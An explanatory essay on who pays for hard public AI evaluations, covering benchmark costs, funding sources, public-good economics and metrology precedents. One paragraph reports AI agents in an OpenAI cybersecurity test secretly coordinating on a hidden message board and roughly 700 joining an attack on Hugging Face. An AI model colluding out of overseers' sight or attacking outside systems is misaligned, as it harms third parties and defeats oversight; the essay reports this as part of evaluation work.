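# Who should pay for hard public AI evaluations, and what is lost when no one does

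## What hard AI evaluations are, what they cost and who pays now

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which is used to compare systems. The tasks might be mathematics problems, bugs in real software or requests to an airline's help desk. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Governments, customers and researchers also use evaluations, both to track progress and to learn whether a model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

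People learn something new from a test only while the best AI systems still fail part of it. Hard public evaluations are tests of this kind whose methods and results anyone can read. They cost a lot to build and run, they soon stop being useful, and most of the people who rely on them contribute nothing, which usually means too few get made. Researchers, governments and developers disagree about who should pay. Their proposals are easier to judge once we know what evaluations cost now and who pays for them.

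### How a hard evaluation is made and replaced

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, maintains one of the best-known hard evaluations, a suite of mostly software tasks on which it compares models with skilled people.

The work starts with people writing tasks. In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for task ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations, according to METR's *Updates*. An earlier version of METR's task suite held 170 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the chart METR draws from the suite, counts 97 tasks from HCAST, a set whose tasks take human software engineers between about a minute and 30 hours. It also counts 66 short single-step tasks and seven research engineering problems from RE-Bench, another METR benchmark.

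Next, other people attempt the tasks. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An attempt by someone who did not write the task can also expose unclear instructions, a missing file or a faulty scoring rule. Some faulty tasks still get through, as in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that a program that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks.

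Test makers then have to decide what to publish. Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, so a question posted online with its answer may end up in a later model's training data. This is called contamination, and a contaminated test can measure memory instead of skill. The standard defence is to keep some questions secret, known as held-out items, so that no one can train a system on them. The cost survey cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who found that seven had no held-out items. Of the other ten, only five held out the right kind of task. For instance, a benchmark meant to show that an agent can cope with unfamiliar websites needs to hold back whole websites, not just new questions about familiar ones.

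The evaluator then runs the models and scores them. METR plots each model's success rate against the time people needed for the tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, which is about eightfold growth a year.

Growth at that speed soon saturates a test, meaning that the best systems all score too high to be told apart. A suite whose longest tasks take a person about 30 hours saturates quickly. Newsroom America reported that for its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR added tasks that it expected to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Developers have the same problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier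 AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic admits that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations."

Length is only part of what makes a replacement good. Transformer criticized METR's earlier headline result for relying on tidy tasks, and said that no model at the time scored above 30% on the messier half, which was closer to an engineer's real work. Messy tasks stay useful as tests for longer, but they take more human effort to write and grade, so labor is the first cost to consider.

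### The cost of writing tasks

Most of this cost is expert time. To learn how people perform on RE-Bench's seven tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. Each attempt could last up to eight hours, so together they may have taken as much as 568 hours of skilled work before any model was scored. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 grading criteria. Someone who understood the paper had to write each criterion, and there are more than 400 per paper.

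Sometimes the upfront expense is computing. Building NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 benchmark for methods that design neural networks, meant training networks in advance and tabulating the results, which took over 100 years of processor time. Researchers could then look up results with almost no computing, instead of spending between one and 100 or more processor-hours on each comparison.

New tasks get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write something the models will fail, and those people can earn well doing other work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that market rates for elite evaluators, though high, may still fall short of the social value of their work, and that public institutes should recruit and pay them. It would help if AI systems could write the tests, but they can't do it well yet. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations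 for the November 2026 update, its staff considered none of them useful.

### The cost of running models

Researchers found ways to make the older language-model benchmarks cheap to run. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models with 42 sets of questions. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues later showed how to cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. Their method runs a small sample of questions on every model and tests only the leaders in full. Another team cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. They chose the most informative questions using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. These methods work because models tend to differ on a small share of the questions, and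 the rest are redundant.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project by Kapoor and colleagues that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs over nine models and nine benchmarks, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. That averages less than $2 a run and about $500 for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. But one pass through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost anywhere from $7.80 with a cheap model to $2,829 with an expensive one. The figures in this table come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

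| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial language model, 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software issues | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers to reproduce | about $9,500 |
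| HAL, all benchmarks | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |

The shortcuts that cut the cost of HELM and MMLU do little for agent benchmarks. A multiple-choice exam is expensive because it has thousands of questions, so dropping most of them removes most of the cost. An agent benchmark may have only 20 or 50 tasks, and each is expensive because the agent works through many rounds of trying something and reading the result. Removing tasks also removes information the evaluator needs, because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The score also depends on the combination of the model, its token budget (how much text it may process) and its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools), so a short list of tasks that ranked last year's combinations correctly may misrank this year's. One study found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent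 set-ups on identical tasks. The best shortcut in the survey keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts have passed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Some tests can be cut down even less. Evaluating a neural network design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, involves training it 80 times, for 12 hours each, on a high-end chip, so the evaluation uses far more computing than training one model.

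Spending more does not reliably buy a better score. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to pay to test it with several set-ups.

Nearly all these prices are for a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how a system will perform when people use it repeatedly. On τ-bench, an agent that passed 60% of tasks on one try passed only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%, so the agent evidently handles some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Only repeated runs reveal this, and running everything eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. HAL has paused its evaluation of new models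 to work on reliability.

Falling computing prices might seem to solve the problem in time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, looked into this with benchmark prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they estimated an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × date + error

With the score rescaled to allow for its ceiling at 100%, the coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. On the knowledge and mathematics tests, it implied that a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The estimate for software engineering looked similar but used only 21 data points. Over the same period, the price of running the newest and best models rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Confirming an ability that models had last year is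 therefore much cheaper now, but a hard evaluation is by definition aimed at the newest models, so its buyer mostly faces the rising price.

Some evaluation work starts only after the runs are over and is more like an accident investigation than a benchmark. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days to examine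 what the agents had done and why. To read everything, they would have had to get through more than 11,000 messages and files a day.

### The cost of access and upkeep

A third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build, can pay to use a released model like any other customer. Before release, it needs the developer's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

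METR (2026), for example, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement. It had ten business days to query the model, with the model's reasoning visible, which was enough for a small number of tests. For most of its assessment, METR relied on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The work took METR staff time, and Anthropic had to provide computing, prepare for the assessment and accept some exposure of its secrets. A bigger budget would not necessarily have given METR more time with the model, because a payer in this position, without legal powers or bargaining strength, can't get a better test simply by spending more.

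Upkeep is perhaps the hardest cost to finance. Someone has to correct bad items, replace leaked or saturated ones, add new models and read the logs for cheating. HAL's own log checks found leaked data in one of its τ-bench scaffolds, which it removed in December 2025. Time-limited grants are a poor fit for this work because it has no natural end date. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that all of them ran on time-limited grants, credits from AI providers or short periods of coordination. None documented a standing operation with its own computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing. Twelve projects from one continent are a small sample, but evaluators anywhere will take other jobs when the money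 stops, and the test will then become outdated.

The field also pays for much of the same work several times. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each run some of the same models on some of the same benchmarks, then publish only a single accuracy figure, so the others can't reuse the results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* promotes a shared format for full results, called Every Eval Ever, and predicts that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression techniques combined. The article comes from users of the format, and the prediction is untested, though it is plausible for agent tests, where compression saves so little. Shared logs can't replace fresh runs on a new model, which matter most for a release decision.

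### Who pays now

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides the most direct evidence on who pays. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers did 68% internally, or about 353, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. These evaluators also share a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, more often than they would if money were distributed among them by chance.

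The 68% is a share of citations and a poor measure of spending, since a cheap question set and a month of expert testing each count as one entry. The study also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI, a research group, is more open than most and lists its clients on its *support us* page, but that list may omit engagements under $30,000. Help in kind is even harder to trace. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. At current prices for agent tests, that could be worth a great deal, and a map of grants and contracts would probably miss it. Tests that a developer commissions and leaves out of its system card don't appear at all.

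Some outside evaluators may receive undisclosed support from developers, which would make them look more independent than they are. Outside testing may also be more common than it appears, because private tests can go unlisted. Neither gap seems likely to change the finding that developers do most of the testing reported in their own system cards.

The organization that pays for an evaluation may not be the one that develops it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from Oxford, distinguishes evaluations developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies. A government could pay for any of the first three kinds, and a foundation could also fund the third. Today's payers are states, foundations, AI developers, customers and volunteers.

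Governments pay by running their own institutes and contracting outside groups. The UK's AI Security Institute runs large agent tests, some with millions of agent steps, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance, though this is a small part of METR's income. Foundations and individual donors fund much of the independent work. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

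Developers support evaluations in more ways than anyone else. They employ internal testers, give evaluators free model usage and commission outside work. According to Epoch AI's client list, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and in 2026 for an audit of its data. The list also includes Google DeepMind, for model evaluations, so one outside organisation can work for two competing developers and, on other contracts, for the EU's AI Office.

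Customers are the firms and investors that buy AI or put money into it. Some pay for research, as the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia have done at Epoch AI. A number of commercial benchmark companies now sell to this market. Many more customers use the results without paying. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes venture capitalists, corporate investors, agencies and foundations as deciding what to fund partly on the basis of benchmark scores, which are free to read once published.

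Volunteers give time and data, and dozens of contributors have added evaluation results to the Every Eval Ever collection. But volunteers can rarely provide computing power. A new PaperBench run costs about $9,500, while uploading the log of an old one costs almost nothing.

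## Why markets may supply too few good tests, and why they may not

Economists have a standard explanation for why something many people want may still go unfunded. It fits hard AI tests fairly well, though companies and foundations have paid for more of them than its simplest version predicts.

### The public-good argument

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson separated goods that only one person can consume, such as a slice of bread, from goods that everyone can share. *Private Good, Externality, Public Good* quotes his definition of the second kind, in which "each individual's consumption of such a good leads to no subtraction" from anyone else's. His examples were national defense and an outdoor circus, according to Hammond's history of the idea, *The Economist as Social Physician*. Because everyone shares the same unit of such a good, it is worth producing whenever its total value to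 all users exceeds the cost. Samuelson saw no way for a market to find that total, because each user does better by hiding how much the good is worth to them and hoping that others will pay. Economists call this free riding.

The usual textbook definition comes from another economist, Richard Musgrave, and adds a second condition. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who don't pay. A benchmark posted online meets both conditions, at least at first.

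Suppose a new test costs $10 million to build and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The test is worth building because its total value is $20 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none does. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead. That agreement is fragile, because a developer that drops out while the other four go ahead still gets the full $4 million benefit without paying.

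A second developer could drop out, and the remaining three would still gain a little, at about $3.3 million each. If a third left, the last two would lose money at $5 million each, and the project would collapse. The test could therefore still be built despite free riding, but all five have a reason to understate their interest and wait, hoping to be one of the two that pay nothing. These figures also leave out the test's value to regulators, customers and researchers. If the test were worth only $8 million to the five developers together, they would never build it, however much it was worth to everyone else.

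Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He expected a free market to spend too little on research because the results are uncertain, because the discoverer can capture only part of their value, and because a finding costs the same to produce however many people use it. In one of his examples, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. The result benefits everyone who uses the metal for that reason, as well as any inventor who reads it and decides to examine related metals. No workable patent law would let the tester charge all of them. The results of an AI evaluation spread in much the same way, to people who buy the model, regulate it or design the next test.

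Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A producer who does manage to charge can fund the work, but any price will keep out somebody who would have benefited, even though sharing the finding with them would cost almost nothing. Arrow concluded that society would get the right amount of research only if a government or some other funder "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" paid for it.

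### How a test loses its value

Arrow's heat-resistant metal stays heat-resistant, but a hard AI test wears out. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, by Mark Esposito, Liu Zhang and Ali Ansari, builds this into a formal model. Each AI system i has a true quality qᵢ that nobody can observe directly. People see only its score:

sᵢ = qᵢ + ξᵢ + εᵢ / B

Here ξᵢ is bias, meaning any systematic gap between score and quality, such as the boost a system gets from having seen the questions in training. The term εᵢ is random noise. B is the test's validity, or how well its questions separate the best systems from one another. For a given true quality, the variance of the score is

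Var(sᵢ | qᵢ) = Var(ξᵢ) + σ² / B²

where σ² is the variance of ε. Halving the validity quadruples the part of the variance that comes from noise. Say that σ is 4 points, that there is no bias, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that one system is truly 5 points better than another. When B is 2, the better system gets the higher score about 96% of the time. When B has dropped to 0.5, it does so about 67% of the time, and a coin toss would manage 50%.

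This holds even for a saturated test, where the best systems all score 98% and repeated runs barely differ. On such a test, a real difference in quality produces only a tiny difference in score, and rescaling the scores to show the difference at its proper size magnifies the noise too. Raising B does not change ξ, which is a more serious limit for anyone funding tests. A hundred extra hard questions will make the scores more precise, but if the questions all suit one kind of system, the scores will still be wrong.

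The validity of the whole test is a weighted sum over its questions:

B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

For question j, ωⱼ is the weight, θⱼ is the difficulty, and zⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. A question with zⱼ = 0.5 counts half as much as it would with zⱼ = 0. The ability of the best current systems is c. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches ability and falls away on both sides, because a question that all systems get right or all get wrong can't rank them. As c rises, the easier questions stop contributing, and the useful information comes from those near the limit of what systems can do.

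Validity then changes from one period to the next like a stock of machinery:

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · Bₜ + A

The loss rate δ rises as systems improve and questions leak, and A is the validity that new questions add. A test stays equally informative only if A equals δB, so a test that loses half its validity each year needs that half rebuilt each year. METR's time horizons have grown roughly eightfold a year, which suggests that δ is high for a fixed set of software tasks.

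The rebuilding may also get more expensive. Let C(θ) be the lowest cost of writing a question of difficulty θ. A useful new question needs a difficulty near c, so it costs about C(c). If C′ is positive, the price of a useful question rises as systems improve. If C″ is also positive, each equal step in difficulty raises the price by more than the last. For example, if the cost is $100 × θ², going from difficulty 10 to 11 adds $2,100 to the price of a question, and going from 20 to 21 adds $4,100. The model assumes both conditions hold. Harder questions surely cost more to write, but whether the cost accelerates is an empirical matter.

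### The evidence from expert pay

*The Benchmark Ceiling* takes its evidence from the records of micro1, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and evaluation material for AI developers. The records cover tasks done by over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned roughly 15 to 25% more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. The premium was almost zero for routine tasks and 35 to 50% for people with scarce credentials doing the hardest tasks.

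The paper also sorts the tasks into four groups by difficulty, using a difficulty rating, the time each task took and how much the quality of the work varied. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest quarter was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. A lawyer who normally earns $100 an hour might get $105 for an easy task and $133 for a hard one. The gap stayed large after further adjustment for time taken, which suggests that buyers were paying for scarce judgment as well as extra time.

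This is reasonable evidence that hard tasks cost more per hour, and the concentration of high pay at the top is consistent with an accelerating cost. But the data come from a single point in time, while the model describes how costs change as AI systems improve, which would take several years of prices to check. The tasks include training work as well as test questions. The average premium probably also reflects self-selection, since professionals are more likely to sign up with a platform that pays more than their usual job. The paper gives no standard errors for the 28-point gap, and the study it cites for the data is still in preparation.

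A working market would also pay highly for a scarce skill. The premium would show underinvestment only if it were less than what the work is worth to society, and the paper concedes that its wage data can't measure that.

The people who wrote the paper also have a stake in its conclusions. Ansari is the founder and chief executive of micro1, which describes itself on its *Ali Ansari* page as a supplier of expert-led data and evaluation to the leading AI labs. Esposito is its chief economist, according to micro1's page for *The Benchmark Ceiling*, which lists only Esposito and Zhang as authors. Zhang is at Harvard. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that micro1's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in October 2026, up from $125 million at the end of 2025. A company that sells experts' time would profit if public institutes took the paper's advice and recruited elite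 evaluators. micro1 uses a similar figure to promote its platform, claiming in an essay that more than 1,000 lawyers earn about 20% more there than in traditional firm roles.

None of this affects the algebra, which anyone can check. It's a good reason to want the wage figures from another source before relying on them, and to look closely at the assumptions in related work. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, conclude that the economy will always need people to evaluate AI and produce data for it. They calculate the long-run share of all labor that goes into this work as

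s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − a)(r + δ))

where γ measures how strongly AI capability raises output, δ is the rate at which that capability goes out of date, a is capital's share of output and r is the discount rate. The share is above zero whenever δ is, and the paper's calibration puts it at 5 to 7%. But in the model only human labor can replace the capability that is lost, so a permanent need for people follows from the set-up. Ansari and colleagues have the same commercial interest, since three of the four work at micro1. If AI systems learned to design hard tests well, the result would no longer hold.

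### How much a private producer would spend

A product can be expensive and wear out quickly, as running shoes do, and still sell for what it is worth. Underinvestment comes from the difference between a test's value to everyone and its value to whoever pays for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls the fraction that a producer captures α, the appropriability of the test. If V is the social value of validity, I is the money invested and C(I) is now the cost of investing it, society does best where

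V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

so that the last dollar spent brings in exactly a dollar of benefit. A private producer stops earlier, where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The paper assumes that each added unit of validity is worth less than the last (V′ > 0, V″ < 0) and that each added unit of investment costs more than the last (C′ > 0, C″ > 0).

A simple case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a test costs I and has a social value of 20√I, both in millions of dollars. Cost per unit is constant for simplicity, since diminishing value is enough to produce the result. An extra million adds about 10/√I in value, which equals its cost when I = 100, so the best investment for society is $100 million. A producer who captures a tenth of the value receives only 2√I and stops investing where 1/√I = 1, at $1 million. In this model, a producer who captures a share α of the value invests α² times the social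 optimum.

| Share captured (α) | Private investment | Social value | Social value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 million | $20 million | $19 million |
| 0.3 | $9 million | $60 million | $51 million |
| 0.5 | $25 million | $100 million | $75 million |
| 0.9 | $81 million | $180 million | $99 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

A producer who captures half the value of a test (α = 0.5) spends only a quarter of the ideal amount, yet society still gets three quarters of the possible net benefit. At α = 0.1, society gets less than a fifth. The severity of the market failure therefore depends mainly on α, and the paper lists its value among the unanswered questions.

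The α² comes from the example's assumption that value grows with the square root of investment. If value grew with the fourth root instead, a producer with α = 0.1 would spend about 5% of the optimum, not 1%. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. As long as more spending creates more value, capturing a smaller share of that value never gives a producer a reason to spend more.

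### Secret tests and worn-out tests

A producer can raise α by keeping the questions secret and charging developers to have their models scored. Economists call such a test a club good because many can use it at once, but its owner can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay. In the case of the five developers, the owner of a test that cost $10 million could charge each of them $3 million. All five would pay, because the test is worth $4 million to each and none could free-ride, and the owner would collect $15 million.

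Arrow's second problem returns, though. A university group that would gain only $50,000 from using the test can't afford the $3 million, even if serving the group would cost the owner little beyond computing time. Buyers also have to trust questions they can't read. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the owner of a private test alone controls access, updates and scoring, and that everyone else depends on that owner's continued effort and funding.

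Keeping a test secret also lets its owner charge for only part of what the test provides. The owner can refuse to score a model, but once a score is public, customers and regulators can use it for free. The owner could charge them too only by keeping the results private, and the test would then no longer be a public evaluation.

Published questions fail the textbook definition in another way, because some uses damage them. Reading a leaderboard takes nothing away from anyone else, but training a model on the questions makes the test less informative for everyone. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training data, and a test in which GPT-4 could work out hidden answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time. A published test is therefore like a fishery open to all, where each catch leaves fewer fish.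 *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls benchmarks non-rival, meaning that one group's use leaves just as much for others, but the term zⱼ in its model describes this kind of depletion. Money alone doesn't protect such a resource. Somebody also has to limit how people use it, which is one reason the paper favors keeping live questions secret.

Economists raised a general form of this objection soon after Samuelson's first paper. Stephen Enke pointed out that highways, hospitals and libraries serve each user less well when more people use them, and Samuelson agreed that many real cases fall between purely public and purely private goods, as Hammond recounts. James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the pure definition "highly restrictive." There is still a case for outside funding of these mixed goods, but there is less reason to infer that nobody will pay unless a government does.

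### The case that markets already supply enough

Private organizations keep paying for hard tests. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three that measure how well AI systems do paid work.

| Test | Built by | Tasks | Tasks made public | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit) and Scale AI (a data company) | 240 | 10 | 29 hours |
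| APEX-Agents | Mercor (a supplier of expert labor) | 480 | 480 | 2 hours |
| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 | 220 | 7 hours |

These were large projects. One person would need more than 9,000 hours to do every GDPval task once. In *Import AI 429*, Clark (2025) called GDPval "extremely well put together." His praise carries some weight because he co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Developers have a strong reason to spend this money, because they steer training by test scores and a misleading test can misdirect a very expensive project. If the $10 million test were worth $12 million to one of the five developers, that developer would pay for all of it, and the other four would benefit for free if it were published. As AI companies grow, more tests should be worth their full cost to a single developer. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress,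 an American think tank, reports that no model scored above 2% on FrontierMath when the test appeared in 2024, and that the best score was 25% within months. The essay argues that whenever a test comes into wide use, the ability it measures improves. If so, a developer that publishes a test can also influence what its competitors work on.

Data companies have a different motive, because a difficult test shows potential customers what their experts can do. A company can give the test away and recover the cost through new contracts, much as a broadcaster gives programs away and earns its money from commercials. This can work even if the company captures little of the test's social value.

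Prizes and small teams can also produce hard tests. IFP reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, drew a thousand contributors with a prize pool of $500,000, though its full cost was much higher. TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, took 3,000 hours of labor worth nearly $1 million. These sums are small compared with the billions companies spend training their largest models.

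Academics build tests partly for the credit, and they combine money from several sources. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, is a university benchmark that makes its data and code public where licenses allow. One of its authors, Ramayya Krishnan, had support from NIST (the US standards agency), a Carnegie Mellon program funded by Accenture, and a gift from Tata Consultancy Services. But the credit may be small. Wohnig and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets lower status than work on models, which encourages people to reuse old data.

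Some of the most useful evaluations aren't public goods. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that a single public score can hide how well a system would perform on one organization's mix of work. A bank that wants to know whether a model can handle its own loan files has good reason to pay for that test itself, and others wouldn't gain much from the result.

This is a good case against the idea that hard tests go unbuilt without public money. Anthropic alone gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for a single AI model. But the economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* predicts too little investment, not an absence of tests. Suppose the social value in the earlier example were ten times larger, at 200√I. A producer with α = 0.1 would now invest $100 million, enough for many tests, but the best amount for society would have risen to $10 billion. Private spending can grow quickly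 and still be only 1% of the optimum. Some of the current spending also isn't market supply, because a foundation that puts up prize money is the kind of funder Arrow thought would be needed.

### Tests that nobody selling AI wants

Those who pay for tests choose what they measure, so even 212 benchmarks can leave out what the public most needs to know. All three tests in Epoch AI's comparison measure useful work, where a high score helps to sell the model. IFP calls the current system "remarkably effective" but sees predictable gaps, because companies favor tests that improve their products and academics favor specialized tasks that they can publish. Its example of a neglected subject is whether AI systems would escalate a serious international crisis. A company might have reason to test for that but still not to share the test.

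*The Benchmark Ceiling* extends its model to cover this. A company can make an effort ℓᵢ to influence how much each question counts:

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ · ℓᵢ · aᵢⱼ

Here ωⱼ⁰ is the weight question j would have without influence, λ is how open the test's design is to influence, and aᵢⱼ shows whether question j favors company i. The company's payoff is its reward from the score, minus what it spends on improving the model, tuning it to the test and influencing the test's design. A company therefore has more reason to influence a test when more depends on its scores.

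Small changes in weight can change which model wins. Suppose a test gives equal weight to coding and honesty. Company A's model scores 90 on coding and 50 on honesty, and company B's scores 60 and 85, so B wins by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for three quarters of the total, A wins by 80 to about 66. Leaving out some of the honesty questions would have the same effect and would be harder for outsiders to notice.

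The paper concludes that the market produces too few independent tests and too many that favor whoever made them. The second claim is less secure, because an incentive to distort a test doesn't show that companies act on it. But a test can also misdirect effort without anyone intending it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, observe that most benchmarks give every question equal weight. In their model, the resulting harm depends on how well each question matches what society wants improved, how easily developers can raise the score on it and how much the results vary. Developers may put their effort into questions where scores are easy to raise but improvement isn't worth much to anyone.

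The public-good model fits tests for dangerous capabilities even less well. It assumes that α lies between 0 and 1, so a producer always gains something from a better test. But if a test shows that an AI model is good at helping with biological weapons, its developer may have to delay the release, add costly safeguards or answer to regulators. That developer's return from a more accurate public test could therefore be negative.

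Developers do test their models for dangerous capabilities, and they have selfish reasons to. A disaster could ruin them, and the law or their own staff may insist on testing. But for most of these purposes it is enough that the company itself knows the results, while publishing the test and its results mainly benefits other people. A developer can therefore spend heavily on these tests and still have little reason to pay for a hard one that outsiders could use to check its findings.

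## The view that governments should pay, as they do for measurement standards

Governments already pay for measurement standards, which markets would probably neglect. Trade and engineering depend on scales, clocks and thermometers that agree, but a company that did the science behind the kilogram couldn't charge everyone who relied on it. Most industrial countries therefore fund a national metrology institute, a laboratory that maintains the country's official units and helps others measure in them. Some researchers and policy groups think governments should fund hard AI tests in much the same way.

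### Where metrology institutes get their money

The American institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works out how to produce each unit as exactly as possible. When a company sends in an instrument, NIST compares it with its own standard and reports the error, and the company can then check its other instruments against that one. NIST offers more than 575 of these calibration services, which help to keep aircraft altitude readings accurate and X-ray doses safe. It also sells more than 1,000 reference materials, which are samples that its staff have carefully measured. A food laboratory, for example, can buy a sample with a known nutrient content and check whether its own equipment measures it correctly. Some of the samples are human DNA from a project called Genome in a Bottle.

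Taxpayers cover most of the cost of measurement standards. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency spent $396 million of public money on core metrology and measurement services in 2025. Customers, including other federal agencies, paid $34 million for calibrations, tests and advice, and bought about $22 million of reference materials. A revolving fund covers the cost of making these materials until sales repay it. Together, the fees and sales equaled about a seventh of the public spending on metrology and about 4% of NIST's total spending, excluding its much larger semiconductor programs.

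This split follows the economics of public goods fairly closely. When NIST calibrates a company's instrument, the company gets most of the benefit and can pay for it, whereas a better method of measuring temperature helps everyone who uses a thermometer, and nobody could bill them all. An AI institute could copy this arrangement by building a test with public money and charging companies to run their models on it.

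Britain's equivalent is the National Physical Laboratory. Its core funding comes through a government program, the National Measurement System, which also supports some smaller laboratories. The National Physical Laboratory earns additional income by selling services. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), set the program's budget at £130 million for 2025/26, rising to £145 million by 2029/30.

National units also have to agree with each other, which is the job of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris. An 1875 treaty created the bureau, and its member states pay annual dues. The dues follow the United Nations' scale, under which richer countries pay more, with a minimum and a maximum. A country could use the meter without paying, but it has a reason to join because membership brings a vote and helps its laboratories get their certificates accepted abroad.

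### Two public tests of software

NIST tests software as well as instruments. The closest precedent for a state-run AI benchmark is its Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, a series of search-system contests that began in 1992. NIST's *About TREC* lists the Department of Defense as a co-sponsor.

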